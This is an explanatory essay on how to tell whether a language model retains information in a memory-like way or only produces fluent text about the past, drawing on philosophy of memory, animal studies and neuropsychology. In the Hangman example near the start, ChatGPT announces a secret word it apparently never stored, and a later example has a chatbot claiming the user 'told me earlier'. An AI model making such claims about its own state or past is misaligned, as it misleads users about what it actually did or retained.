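# How to tell memory-like organisation in a language model from fluent text

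## Where a language model can keep information

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models that their makers have trained further to reply usefully in conversation. Those replies often contain sentences about the past, such as that the chatbot remembers what a user mentioned earlier, learned something in training, or made up its mind a moment ago. People who use such sentences are usually reporting something they have retained, but a language model can produce them without having retained anything of the kind, because its training text is full of them.

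In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) describe a game of Hangman they began in November 2025 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.1. They asked it to host, think of a secret word and print only the blanks. ChatGPT replied that it was thinking of a secret word and showed five blanks. When asked whether the word had an A, it said no and listed A as a wrong guess. A human host who played like this would have a word in mind.

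There are two rival explanations of the announcement. The first is that the system has memory-like organisation, meaning that an earlier event (here, choosing a word) created a state that persists, keeps items apart, and helps produce a later answer. Keeping items apart means that the state for "plant" differs from the state for "chess" in a way that can affect later answers. The second, the fluent-narrative explanation, is that the system generates each reply afresh as plausible text, without using any retained state of this kind. Hosts of Hangman normally announce that they have a word, so an announcement is the likely continuation whether or not the system has chosen one.

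Both explanations predict the announcement, so it does not show which is correct. They make different predictions about questions that the visible conversation leaves open. If the system stored a word, its answers should all fit that word, even when the experimenter copies the conversation and asks each copy a different question. Something inside the system should also vary with the word chosen, and removing it should change the answers. If the system composes its replies afresh, each reply should fit the text on the screen, but the replies in two copies of the conversation may well fit different words, and there will be no stored word to remove.

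The experimenters then asked ChatGPT whether the word was written down anywhere, and invited it to admit that it had none. ChatGPT did so and called its earlier claim role-play. This admission does not settle the matter, because it is also fluent text and the question strongly suggested the answer. The way the system is built provides better evidence. The word appeared nowhere in the conversation and, according to Baldelli and colleagues, GPT-5.1 produced no private reasoning for this game in which it could have written one. How much this evidence counts for depends on how a model works and where it could have stored a word.

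### How a model produces a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because of the randomness, the same conversation can continue differently on different runs.

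Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then revises the list at every position in the text. These temporary numbers are called activations. The weights are fixed numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how each layer revises the lists.

A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Each attention component, or head, computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with "keys" computed at earlier positions, and brings over information (the "values") mostly from the positions whose keys match best. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of memory designs, describes attention as a content-addressable working memory, meaning that it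 finds earlier material by its content rather than by an address.

The order of a language model's layers is easy to confuse with the order of its tokens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares memory research on brains and on language models. It points out that early and late layers are steps within a single prediction, whereas earlier and later tokens are stages in the growth of the text. An activation in an early layer is therefore not an older memory than one in a late layer.

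### The weights

Training adjusts a language model's weights over an enormous body of text to improve the model's predictions. The weights then store what is called parametric knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or how a Hangman host talks. This knowledge lasts until somebody trains the model again or edits the weights directly.

Salehjahromi and colleagues note that ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A conversation can change them only if a developer later trains the model on it. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its programming interface without explicit consent, according to its programmers' guide *Conversation state*. So the weights of GPT-5.1 could not have held a record of a word chosen during a game.

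A model's weights could still hold a habit, though. When Baldelli and colleagues made various models reveal their Hangman words, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave "planet" far more often than chance would suggest. A model with a strong enough habit would give consistent answers in every game without having stored anything during any of them, so a test that looks only at consistency could mistake the habit for memory.

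A company's staff can inspect the weights of its closed models, such as GPT-5.1, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. The weights are numbers, with no labels for facts or their sources. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates storage inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion.

### The text in the context window

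The context window is the text a model can read while it produces its next token. It includes users' messages, developers' standing instructions and documents, tool results, and the model's own replies as it writes them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists sizes of up to a million tokens for newer Claude models and 200,000 for others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A conversation that seems continuous to the user is a series of separate runs of the model. OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless". The software around the model has to resend the earlier messages with each new one or load them from storage. If it leaves a message out, the model can't use it in the next reply. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some chat applications drop the oldest text. Others use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter version. The model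 can also fail to use text that is in the window, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

Users can read their own messages and the model's replies, but often not the developer's instructions, and sometimes much more of the context is hidden from them. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in condensed form and is not meant to be human-readable. A word may therefore be in the context even if it does not appear on the screen.

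### Activations

A model produces activations as it runs, and they normally disappear when the run ends. Users of a chat application never see them, but researchers can record them if they run the model themselves or have help from the company that runs it.

A server's key-value cache temporarily stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them for each new token. Han and colleagues treat this as session memory by default, which becomes long-term only if a system deliberately stores and reuses the cache. While the cached text remains in the model's context, the cache saves time but adds no information, because running the same text through the same weights would produce the same values, apart from rounding. If the server drops some of the text but keeps values computed while that text was in context, those values can still carry traces of it.

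In the Hangman case, the activations over the phrase "thinking of a secret word" might already favour one candidate. The phrase stays in the conversation, so the model would recompute or reload the same activations on every later turn, and attention could draw on them when a guess comes in. The answers could then all fit that word even though it was never written down.

The public conversation and a model's weights could together determine a secret word in a guessing game, and a proof by Baldelli and colleagues does not rule this out. The proof supposes that a chatbot's reply depends only on the public conversation, and that two words both fit the conversation so far. For some guess, the rules then require one reply if the first word is the secret and a different reply if it is the second. The chatbot's reply probabilities are the same in either case, because the conversation is the same,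 so it cannot be right in both. The argument is sound for a secret that could have been different while the text stayed the same, but it does not apply to a word that the text and weights together determine. Only experiments can show whether models do fix on a word in this way, and in the same researchers' tests, models with only the public conversation seldom stuck to one.

### Private reasoning text

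Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. This text is made of ordinary tokens and takes up room in the context window while the model works on its reply. But the user does not see it in full, and it may be removed before the next message.

Gemini 3 shows a summary of its reasoning. When Baldelli and colleagues played a secret-word game with it, the summary for the first turn gave the word as GALAXY, but the summary for the second gave it as JUNGLE. Gemini then replied that the word had no A, although GALAXY has two. The system apparently chose a word and wrote it down, but no longer had that choice a turn later. A summary is a weaker record than the reasoning itself, but the wrong answer about the A also suggests that the first choice was lost.

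Baldelli and colleagues attribute the failure to chat interfaces that discard reasoning between turns, which was the usual practice at the time but has since changed. OpenAI's older guide, *Reasoning models*, describes reasoning tokens as discarded after each turn. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, that family of models keeps reasoning from all turns by default, while earlier models keep only the current turn's. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar change. The interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on, but strips it for Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model in the Hangman demonstration. These guides cover the interfaces that programmers use, and a company's own chat application may behave differently. Still, the general claim that a chatbot cannot carry a private choice from one turn to the next is out of date. If the reasoning is retained,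 a line in which the model chooses GALAXY would still be in the context when the player guesses A, and it would literally be a state left by an earlier event.

Outsiders can seldom check a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and sends the full text in encrypted form. Open models are easier to examine because whoever runs one can read its raw reasoning. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says developers should drop that reasoning from later turns once the model has given its final answer.

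### External stores

An external store keeps information outside the model's weights, in a file of notes, a database or a set of saved records. The model may write to it by calling a tool, or a separate program may pick out facts from the conversation and save them there. Records last until someone deletes them or a time limit runs out. OpenAI, for instance, saves individual responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit on conversation records created through its interface.

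Whoever operates the store can read it and may let users read it too, so it is the easiest of the five places to inspect. But a record affects an answer only after the software fetches it and puts it into the context window, and it helps only if it contains the right information. In one Hangman run that Baldelli and colleagues print, the memory program Mem0 recorded the player's guesses and the rules of the game but no secret word, whereas an agent with a private notepad had written down "planet". Both systems had memory in the commercial sense, but only the notepad contained anything that could support the sentence "I'm thinking of a word".

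### Terms from psychology, and what the dispute is about

Writers on language models borrow three terms from the study of human memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events a person has lived through, including when and where they happened and how they felt. Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts and meanings, independent of when or where the person learned them. Working memory holds a small amount of information for use in the current task.

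Researchers usually match semantic memory with the weights, working memory with the context window, and episodic memory with dated records in an external store. This scheme is useful but imprecise. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), another survey, treats the context window as the main carrier of working memory, and Anthropic also calls the context window "working memory", while Baldelli and colleagues say that standard chat lacks a *private* working memory, meaning a notepad that the user cannot see. The use of "parametric memory" varies too. Han and colleagues apply it to activations and caches as well as weights, while Salehjahromi and colleagues limit parametric knowledge to what training leaves in the weights. The narrower use is safer because a fact learned in training and a value computed a second ago have quite different origins. Han and colleagues also caution that the episodes a system retrieves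 are engineered records, not human recollections.

Language models retain information, but people dispute which retained state, if any, lies behind a given claim to remember. A chatbot draws on its weights when it names the capital of France, and on the text in its window when it repeats a name from ten messages back. The sentence "I remember that you prefer tea" could rest on a note in a store, a message still in view, or only a guess that somebody who writes British English probably drinks tea. The guess also uses retained information, because the weights supply the association, but the sentence claims that the information came from an event involving this user, and in this case it didn't.

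A chatbot may also word such a sentence as a memory of something it lived through. Salehjahromi and colleagues hold that language models have no lived episodic memory, which would make the sentence false if taken literally, even when it is based on an accurate note. Philosophers have never agreed on what remembering requires, so it remains an open question whether these systems can remember in some less demanding sense.

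## What would make it memory

The four conditions so far are that memory-like organisation must come from an earlier event, persist, keep items separate, and be used in the answer. Human and animal memories suggest a fifth, that a fragment of an experience can bring back the rest. Several ordinary things meet three or four of these conditions, though nobody would say they remember anything, so it helps to consider each condition separately.

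### Five conditions and some hard cases

A woman may correctly say that a bee stung her when she was eighteen months old, but know this only because her father told her. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, use a bee sting of this kind to separate factual knowledge of one's past from personal memory. The woman has retained something from an earlier event, but that event was her father telling her about the sting, not the sting itself. The origin condition therefore has to specify which event the retained information came from. A chatbot's correct statement about its own training can likewise come from a published description of that training.

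The persistence requirement is easier to meet. A diary keeps its contents for decades with less distortion than a brain does. Information can also persist without staying in one object if it is copied, as when someone transfers an old diary to a new notebook or a chat application resends the whole conversation with each request. It is lost only if the chain of copies breaks, as when Gemini lost its choice of GALAXY between turns.

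A lookup table, which pairs each expected question with a fixed answer, keeps items completely separate, so changing one row leaves the others as they were. Brains probably separate items less completely. In *Beyond the causal theory?* (2018), a review of the philosophy of memory, Michaelian and Robins contrast the traditional view, on which each memory is a distinct state with its own content, with Sutton's view that every experience adjusts one shared network and the resulting patterns overlap. A language model's weights resemble Sutton's network, since training on each text adjusts many of the same numbers. Human memory might fail a test that required items to be stored in separate places, so separation is better defined by effects. A change to what the system holds about one item should alter answers about that item and leave most other answers unchanged.

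The lookup table fails on partial cues. If it lists "Henderson, 14 Mill Road" and someone asks for the Hendersons near the mill, it returns nothing. Salehjahromi and colleagues use the term "pattern completion" for recovering a fuller representation from incomplete input, and they find versions of it in both brains and language models. A model that can recite a well-known poem will often continue correctly from half a line in the middle. It has retained the poem, but it can recite it without having retained any occasion on which it encountered the poem. Most adults know nursery rhymes in the same way. The cue has to be partial because a correct reply to a question that already contains the answer isn't evidence that the model has retained anything.

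The last condition, causal use, excludes the diary that nobody opens. But a record can also be used in a way that few people would call remembering. In an example by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, a student who cannot remember his chemistry burns the formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the exam. The marks came from his reading, lasted, and produced his answers, but he can reproduce only what they record. Martin and Deutscher hold that he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book.

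Martin and Deutscher compare the student with imaginary creatures who receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. These creatures never ask the box questions. They recall the past just as people do, and Martin and Deutscher count this as remembering. So the location of a record does not determine whether using it counts as remembering. A chatbot whose software pastes saved notes into the context window seems closer to the student, because the model reads the notes as it would any other text. One could also treat the model and its store as a single system, like a creature with its box. Either description is workable, but anyone making a claim about memory has to specify which system they mean. Since the student's palm meets most of the five conditions, memory-like organisation is weaker than remembering.

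### The causal theory

Martin and Deutscher gave these examples in "Remembering" (1966), the standard statement of the causal theory of memory. They argued that a person remembers something if and only if three conditions hold. First, the person now represents the past thing within certain limits of accuracy. Second, the person observed it when it happened or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it. Third, the past experience was "operative" in producing a state, or a succession of states, that was finally operative in producing the present representation.

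The third condition, a causal connection between the experience and the later representation of it, is central to the theory. Michaelian and Robins illustrate it with Roger, who attends a magic show and then loses all memory of his past in an accident. He later invents stories about his past, and one happens to match the show in every detail. Roger saw the show and represents it accurately, but he is not remembering it, because there is no causal connection between his experience and the story.

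Martin and Deutscher concluded that the causal connection must run through a memory trace, a state that the experience left in the rememberer. Suppose that Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane later describes it back to him. Roger's experience is now a cause of what he says, but only through Lane, so he has relearned about the show rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher did allow prompting, and Lane may supply a great deal, provided that a state retained in Roger also helps cause what he says.

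In another case, a hypnotist at the show leaves Roger suggestible, and he later believes whatever Lane tells him about the show. The experience left a lasting state that helps to produce Roger's account, but that state is only a readiness to believe Lane. So the trace must also supply the content. Martin and Deutscher expressed this by calling the trace a "structural analogue" of the experience, with at least as many features as the details the person can relate. Michaelian and Robins drop the phrase because it ties the theory to a disputed view of how mental states represent things, but they still require a trace to be a distinct state with a distinct content.

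On the causal theory, a cause can be operative even if something else would have produced the same result in its absence. An experimenter who removes a stored state and still gets the right answer has therefore not shown that the system made no use of that state, because a backup may have taken over. The theory also implies that a painter who paints a scene from his own past is remembering it, even if he believes he is inventing it. Saying "I remember" is then unnecessary for memory as well as insufficient, so a chatbot's claim or denial that it remembers is weak evidence.

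A language model can satisfy much of this theory within a conversation. When a chatbot repeats a name from ten messages back, the user's message produced the text in the context window, the text stayed there, and the chatbot took the name from it. The obstacle is the second condition, because Martin and Deutscher wrote about people who observe things, and it is doubtful whether a program that receives text observes anything.

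### The simulation theory

Psychologists now widely agree that remembering is reconstructive, meaning that the brain produces at least part of a recollection at the moment of recall. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a crash in poor light and later recalls a green car as blue. After someone she trusts tells her the car was green, she gradually comes to remember it that way. Her improved recollection does not count as remembering the colour under Martin and Deutscher's conditions, because the original trace gave the wrong colour and she learned the right one from the later conversation.

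Kourken Michaelian built a rival theory on findings of this kind. Several experiences can contribute to one trace, and several traces to one recollection, so the event itself may contribute much, little or nothing to a recollection of it. Michaelian argues that the same mental process can be at work even when it contributes nothing. He also cites evidence that people use a single system to remember the past and imagine the future. That system can imagine next week's dinner without a trace of it, so by analogy it need not draw on a trace of last week's dinner to represent that one. Michaelian concludes that remembering an event is imagining it through a reliable process, one that tends to produce mostly accurate representations. This view, called the simulation theory, requires no causal trace of the remembered event.

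The argument from analogy seems the weaker part. A past dinner can have left a trace, unlike a future one, and a shared system might use such traces whenever they exist. Defenders of the causal theory can also accommodate reconstruction. Robins, and Michaelian himself in earlier work, proposed that a recollection may contain new material as long as some of its content comes from the event. Michaelian later replied that nothing interesting about the process changes when that share falls from a little to none.

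Robins has also questioned whether the simulation theory can tell remembering from confabulation, which is giving a false account of the past without meaning to deceive. Michaelian answers that remembering requires a reliable process, and the process behind confabulation usually gets things wrong. This requirement would exclude Roger's lucky story, but it does less to exclude what he learned from Lane, if Lane is truthful. Michaelian and Robins leave open whether the theory needs a further condition to rule out relearning.

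The two theories can give opposite verdicts on the same reply from a chatbot. Suppose a user mentions at the start of a long conversation that she lives in Leeds, and the software later drops that message. Asked where she lives, the chatbot infers the answer from her complaints about local trains and writes, "You told me earlier that you live in Leeds." The sentence is true. On the causal theory it is not a case of remembering, because nothing left by the dropped message supplied the answer. On the simulation theory it might be one, provided that the model's reconstructions of lost conversation are usually right. (Michaelian was describing how people imagine their own pasts, so applying his theory to a text generator is already a stretch.)

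A supporter of the causal theory would want to know how altering the retained state affects the answer, while a supporter of the simulation theory would first ask for a record of accuracy over many conversations. The announcement in Hangman does not count as memory under either theory if the system never chose a word, because there was no choice to recall.

Memory-like organisation requires a retained state, as memory does in the causal theory. Even if Michaelian is right about the word "remember", the chatbot in the Leeds example had no record of being told.

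### Confabulation

People with certain brain injuries can describe their past fluently without remembering it accurately. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch described one of the best-known cases in 1989. His patient, called HW, had frontal lobe damage and said he had been married for about four months, when it had been more than thirty years. He also said, correctly, that he had four children, and gave the eldest's age as 32. When the interviewer asked how he could have children like that after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted.

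HW wasn't lying, and his explanation was a sensible way to reconcile the two things he had said, but it was false. He seems to have made it up on the spot to answer the question, which is roughly what the fluent-narrative explanation proposes for a chatbot. Healthy people can do something similar. Sutton and Windhorst cite work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues in which people felt they remembered events that never happened. They think true and false recollections probably involve the same processes in general and feel the same to the person remembering. If so, we can't tell from the detail of an account or the speaker's sincerity whether it draws on a trace of the event.

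But HW also knew how many children he had, so he had retained something about his family despite his false account of the marriage. Likewise, a chatbot that invents one memory may still have retained other information. Conversely, some people with amnesia learn things that they cannot later report having learned.

### Memory in animals that cannot report

Researchers who study animals have never had verbal reports to rely on. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment on western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and return for it later. The jays prefer wax worms (wax-moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms rot and peanuts don't. Each bird hid one food in one part of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in another part. When it was allowed to search four hours after that, the worms were still good if it had hidden them second, but had gone bad if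 it had hidden them first, 124 hours earlier.

One group of birds had learned in earlier trials that old worms rot. For a second group, the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones, so these birds could not learn this. In the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand so that the birds could not see or smell where it had been. After the short delay, the birds that knew about rotting searched mainly where they had hidden worms, but after the long delay they switched to the peanut sites. The second group preferred the worm sites after both delays. If jays simply forgot worms faster than peanuts, both groups should have switched.

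The birds had to combine what they had hidden, where, and how long ago to choose as they did. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory because the experiment could not show whether a jay relives the act of hiding. A simpler explanation of the time element is that a bird might learn to avoid worm sites whenever its memory of them has grown faint, without recording when it hid the worms. William Roberts and colleagues (2008) found that rats in a comparable maze task relied on how long ago they had found food, not on when.

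Clayton, Dickinson and Timothy Bussey turned this approach into three behavioural criteria in 2003. The memory's content must include what happened, where and when. Its structure must bind these elements together, so that the animal can tell apart two episodes that share some of them. Its use must be flexible, so that the animal can apply later knowledge to an old memory. In one test of flexibility, jays hid crickets and peanuts, then learned that crickets spoil sooner than the birds had expected. When they returned to the earlier caches, they favoured the peanuts. A habit fixed when they hid the food could not have produced that change.

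The criteria also apply to a language model because they concern what a subject does with information about an event. A tester might tell a model where several objects are and when each was put there, and much later mention that someone emptied one of the cupboards at noon. The test also needs an equivalent of the precaution with the sand, because if the original messages are still in the context window, the model can read the answer off the text, much as a jay could if the food lay in plain view. That would still be use of retained text, but to test any other store, the tester must first remove the messages.

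### What training keeps

The jays remembered particular acts of hiding. Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that training cannot give a language model anything comparable for the texts it learned from, because training is a form of compression and compression keeps what recurs. The form of a citation recurs millions of times, so a model learns what "Smith (2019) shows that" looks like and where such phrases belong. But the relation between that citation and what Smith's text shows is particular to one text, and Kelly holds that compression does not preserve it as a link anyone could follow back. A model that prints the citation has produced a likely continuation, whereas a scholar who cites Smith has read the work and judged what it supports, and others can in principle retrace those steps.

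Kelly expects larger models to write more convincing citations without restoring the link. In a system that searches documents before answering, Kelly argues, the search component supplies the link and the part that generates text works as before, so such a system is not a counterexample.

This argument is based on how training works, with no experiment behind it, and it relies heavily on the idea of "what recurs". Facts about sources can recur too. Many pages say that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and a model can learn this as it learns any other fact. Kelly can accept that, because knowing who wrote a book is different from having a route back to the page where you learned it. Similarly, the woman with the bee sting might know a lot about bees and still have no route back to the sting.

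If Sutton is right that experiences blend in one network, a person's recollection may not lead back to a single event either, and Michaelian and Robins use this point against the causal theory. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a companion paper, Kelly describes a model's outputs as reconstructions rather than retrievals, but human recall is also reconstructive. Brains may also mark individual episodes, since Salehjahromi and colleagues cite recordings of human neurons that respond to specific combinations of elements within one episode. A model's weights contain no such marker of the documents that shaped them. Kelly's conclusion therefore seems right as a default for the weights, and anyone who claims that a model can trace a fact to its training source needs to provide evidence. The argument does not apply to the context window, where a user's message keeps its wording and its place in the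 conversation.

### A ladder of claims

People who say that a language model "has memory" may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

1. **Retention:** information from earlier is still available to the system. A diary, a lookup table and a model that recites a poem all qualify. Every trained language model does too, so evidence of retention alone seldom settles a dispute.

2. **Memory-like organisation:** a state left by a specified event meets all five conditions. Whoever makes this claim has to name the event, the state and the interval between the event and the answer. The scrub-jays provide good evidence for it, with some doubt about how they track time. A chatbot that uses a name from earlier in the conversation has a fair case, and one that announces a Hangman word has none until somebody finds a state that fixes the word.

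3. **A record of the system's own past:** the retained state also represents the event as something that happened to this system, and it does so because the event happened. The woman with the bee sting lacks such a record of the sting, although everything she says about it is true. If Kelly is right, a model's weights hold no such record of its training. A dated log of a chatbot's earlier conversations could qualify, if the chatbot uses it and the log identifies the conversations as its own.

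Some theorists, including the psychologist Stanley Klein, argue that genuine memory also requires a sense of having lived through the event oneself. Klein and Shaun Nichols describe a patient, RB, who could retrieve information from his past but lacked what they call a "sense of mineness" about it. On Klein's view, RB was not really remembering. The claim about a system's own past, as worded here, doesn't require this sense, so a chatbot's log could satisfy it even if the chatbot has no subjective experience.

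## Behavioural dissociations

Clayton and Dickinson found out what their jays remembered by changing the conditions and watching where the birds searched. The same approach works with a chatbot. If its answer about an earlier event draws on a retained state, interfering with that state should make the answer less accurate but no less fluent. If the chatbot is only composing plausible text, its accuracy depends on how easy the details are to guess. Psychologists call a result in which one ability is impaired and another is not a dissociation. They learned how to interpret dissociations, and which interpretations to avoid, largely by studying people with brain damage.

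### Two patients

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., had severe epilepsy. The surgeon William Scoville operated on the inner part of both his temporal lobes, which reduced the seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, a review of famous neurological cases.

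This is a single dissociation, because the damage impaired one ability (lasting memory) and spared another (short-term memory). Lasting memory may simply be harder, so this pattern doesn't establish that the brain has a separate system for each. Repeating a phone number straight away is easier than recalling it the next day, so moderate damage to a single memory system might cause failure on the harder task but not the easier one.

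Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, described a patient, K.F., who had great difficulty repeating what he had just heard. He also did badly on recognition tests that required no speech, so the trouble was not just in getting the words out. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, a first-hand history of this research, puts the digit span of such patients at around two, although they could still learn new material for the long term. K.F.'s case makes it much less likely that a patient with the opposite problem fails at long-term learning just because it is supposedly harder. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, in which different kinds of damage impair each ability while sparing the other.

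### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot the minutes of an imaginary council meeting and asks it to write an account of the meeting. The tester counts the details it gets right, and readers who haven't seen the minutes rate the prose for fluency. The tester then repeats the task twice, once after replacing the minutes in the context window with a short summary, and once with the full minutes but forbidding the chatbot to use the hundred most common English words. The numbers in this example are invented.

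| Condition | Details correct (out of 100) | Fluency rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 80 | 80 |
| Summary instead of minutes | 40 | 80 |
| Common words forbidden | 80 | 40 |

The ban on common words lowered fluency to 40 but left recall at 80, so recall can't simply be more fragile than fluency. With the summary alone, the tester would have had only a single dissociation, which difficulty could explain. Fluent prose might be so easy for a language model that hardly anything disrupts it, while any disruption impairs recall.

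The argument works even if the two drops differ in size, which matters because a 40-point fall in a rating has no exact equivalent in forgotten details. However, each score must have room to change. A chatbot that scores 100 on an easy quiz might lose much of the information it holds before its score falls, so an unchanged maximum score is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

### Objections from psychology

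John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that even a double dissociation need not involve two processes. Their objection applies to the table above. The chatbot might have a single setting that controls how closely it copies its source. When the setting is low, the chatbot writes smooth prose but leaves out details (40 and 80). When it is high, the chatbot strings together fragments of the minutes (80 and 40), and in the middle it does well on both. If one manipulation merely lowered this setting and the other raised it, one process would have produced the whole table.

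Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for what they called a reversed association, where two scores move in opposite directions across some conditions and in the same direction across others. Suppose a third manipulation lowered both scores to 60. If each score only rises or only falls as a single underlying variable increases, that variable alone could not produce both patterns, so something else must also be varying.

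David Plaut raised a different problem in "Double dissociation without modularity" (1995). He worked with a small artificial neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read words aloud by way of their meanings. No part of the network was reserved for concrete words or for abstract ones. When Plaut damaged the connections leading from spelling to meaning, the network lost more abstract words than concrete ones. When he severely damaged a set of connections that cleaned up errors in the meanings, it lost more concrete words, because these had richer meanings in the network and relied more on the clean-up. The network did contain specialised parts, but an observer who inferred separate stores for concrete and abstract words would have been wrong about what those parts did. Plaut also found that equal amounts of damage in the same place could have quite different effects, depending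 on which connections were lost, so a striking pattern in a single patient can be misleading.

Plaut's result matters here because a language model is also a network in which the same weights serve many purposes. (Researchers can disable chosen components of a model directly, which gives them more control than an accident or an operation gives a neurologist.)

Psychologists still disagree about whether the human evidence supports separate short-term stores. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, tested ten patients. Nine had short spans for digits, letters and words but perceived, understood and produced single words normally. The researchers took these results as support for separate stores. Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer objected. Bormann (2026) describes the rival view in his reply, *Both dissociations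 need to be considered*: short-term memory is activated long-term knowledge, with some extra means of keeping items in order or easily accessible. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, thinks the critics are disputing a claim nobody makes, that patients with short spans make no use of long-term knowledge.

Logie's point also applies to chatbots, where recall and fluency can dissociate even if they share most of a model's machinery. A double dissociation makes it very unlikely that they differ only in difficulty, and a reversed association also rules out a single trade-off between them. Neither result shows that the model has a separate memory module, or where in the system any retained state is. To distinguish memory-like organisation from fluent narrative, however, a tester needs only evidence that accurate answers depend on something that fluent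 prose doesn't require.

### Human-like errors

Other researchers have looked for memory in language models by checking whether the models make the same mistakes as people. When people learn a list of words, they recall the beginning and the end better than the middle, so a graph of recall against position is U-shaped.

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, tested recall in GPT-J, an open model with about six billion weights. He gave it lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text and then the start of a sentence from the list, "Paul has a". An answer counted as correct if the noun to which GPT-J gave the highest probability was the one on the list. GPT-J recalled facts at either end of the list better than those in the middle. Extra detail about a fact also made it easier for the model to recall, and repeating the list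 helped more after a gap than immediately, as it does with people.

Janik argued that GPT-J had mostly learned these effects from its training text, and suggested that human memory shapes how people arrange what they write. He argued this partly because the smallest model in another family did no better on the last items, although it encoded position in the same way as the larger ones, which suggests that the design alone doesn't produce the effect. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports the same U shape in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and attributes the advantage of late items to a built-in decay that favours recent tokens. (The paper also cites Janik for the view that the effects come from the transformer's design, which is nearly the opposite of his conclusion.) If both explanations are right, a human-like curve can come from how people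 write in one model and from a decay rule in another, and neither has to resemble what happens in a brain.

Newer models no longer show the curve on short lists. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 lists of 12 words, and the model recognised every word regardless of its position.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. The tasks included repeating digits forwards and backwards, retelling a story, and answering questions about routes on a map. With ordinary instructions, the models were close to perfect on all ten. Every model repeated sequences of up to 20 digits, whereas people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to behave like human participants made no difference on the digit task and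 little on most others.

The researchers then built a version that could keep only four short notes and had to answer from the notes alone. Its scores were much closer to human ones, especially on the digit task, but its mistakes were not. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time, while the four-note version did so 94.1% of the time, often because it cut the sequence short. Models whose instructions only reminded them that human memory is limited did so 56.1% of the time, and tended to reproduce the whole sequence with a digit or two changed in the middle. So a system can have a human-like score and still lose information in a different way from people.

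*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes a similar gap in reading. People read predictable words faster, and for years better language models gave better estimates of reading times. Since about 2022 the relationship has reversed, and the models that predict text best now give worse estimates. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory, both for training text and for earlier words in a passage. A model may predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a fact many readers have forgotten or never knew. And when a passage repeats earlier text, a model may give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people speed up far less than they would if they had memorised the passage. This is an opinion article, and some of its evidence is correlational, but it agrees with the digit results. Models often retain text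 better than people do, and a system can fail a test of human-likeness for that reason.

A system that has remembered nothing can also pass such a test. *Towards a psychology of machines* (Ulakci et al., 2025) used 45 sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each followed a sentence that fitted it (Bill has chronic alcoholism) or one that didn't (Bill likes to play golf). GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how memorable the misleading sentence was. Separately, 85 people read such pairs and then took a surprise recognition test. People recognised more sentences after a fitting context, and both models had rated those sentences as more memorable. When the context didn't fit, even a slight connection between the two sentences was associated with better memory in people and higher ratings from GPT-4.

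The models rated how memorable the sentences in their prompts were, but took no memory test themselves. Ulakci et al. say that the models lack human-like memory, and present the result as a way to study people, for which it may well be useful. It provides almost no evidence of memory in the models, because general knowledge of language was enough to produce the human pattern.

### The Oxford study of invented words

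The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* summarises a study of word formation. It likens the model's behaviour to that of a system in which each occurrence of a word in the training text had left its own memory trace. The main experiments used GPT-J, not ChatGPT.

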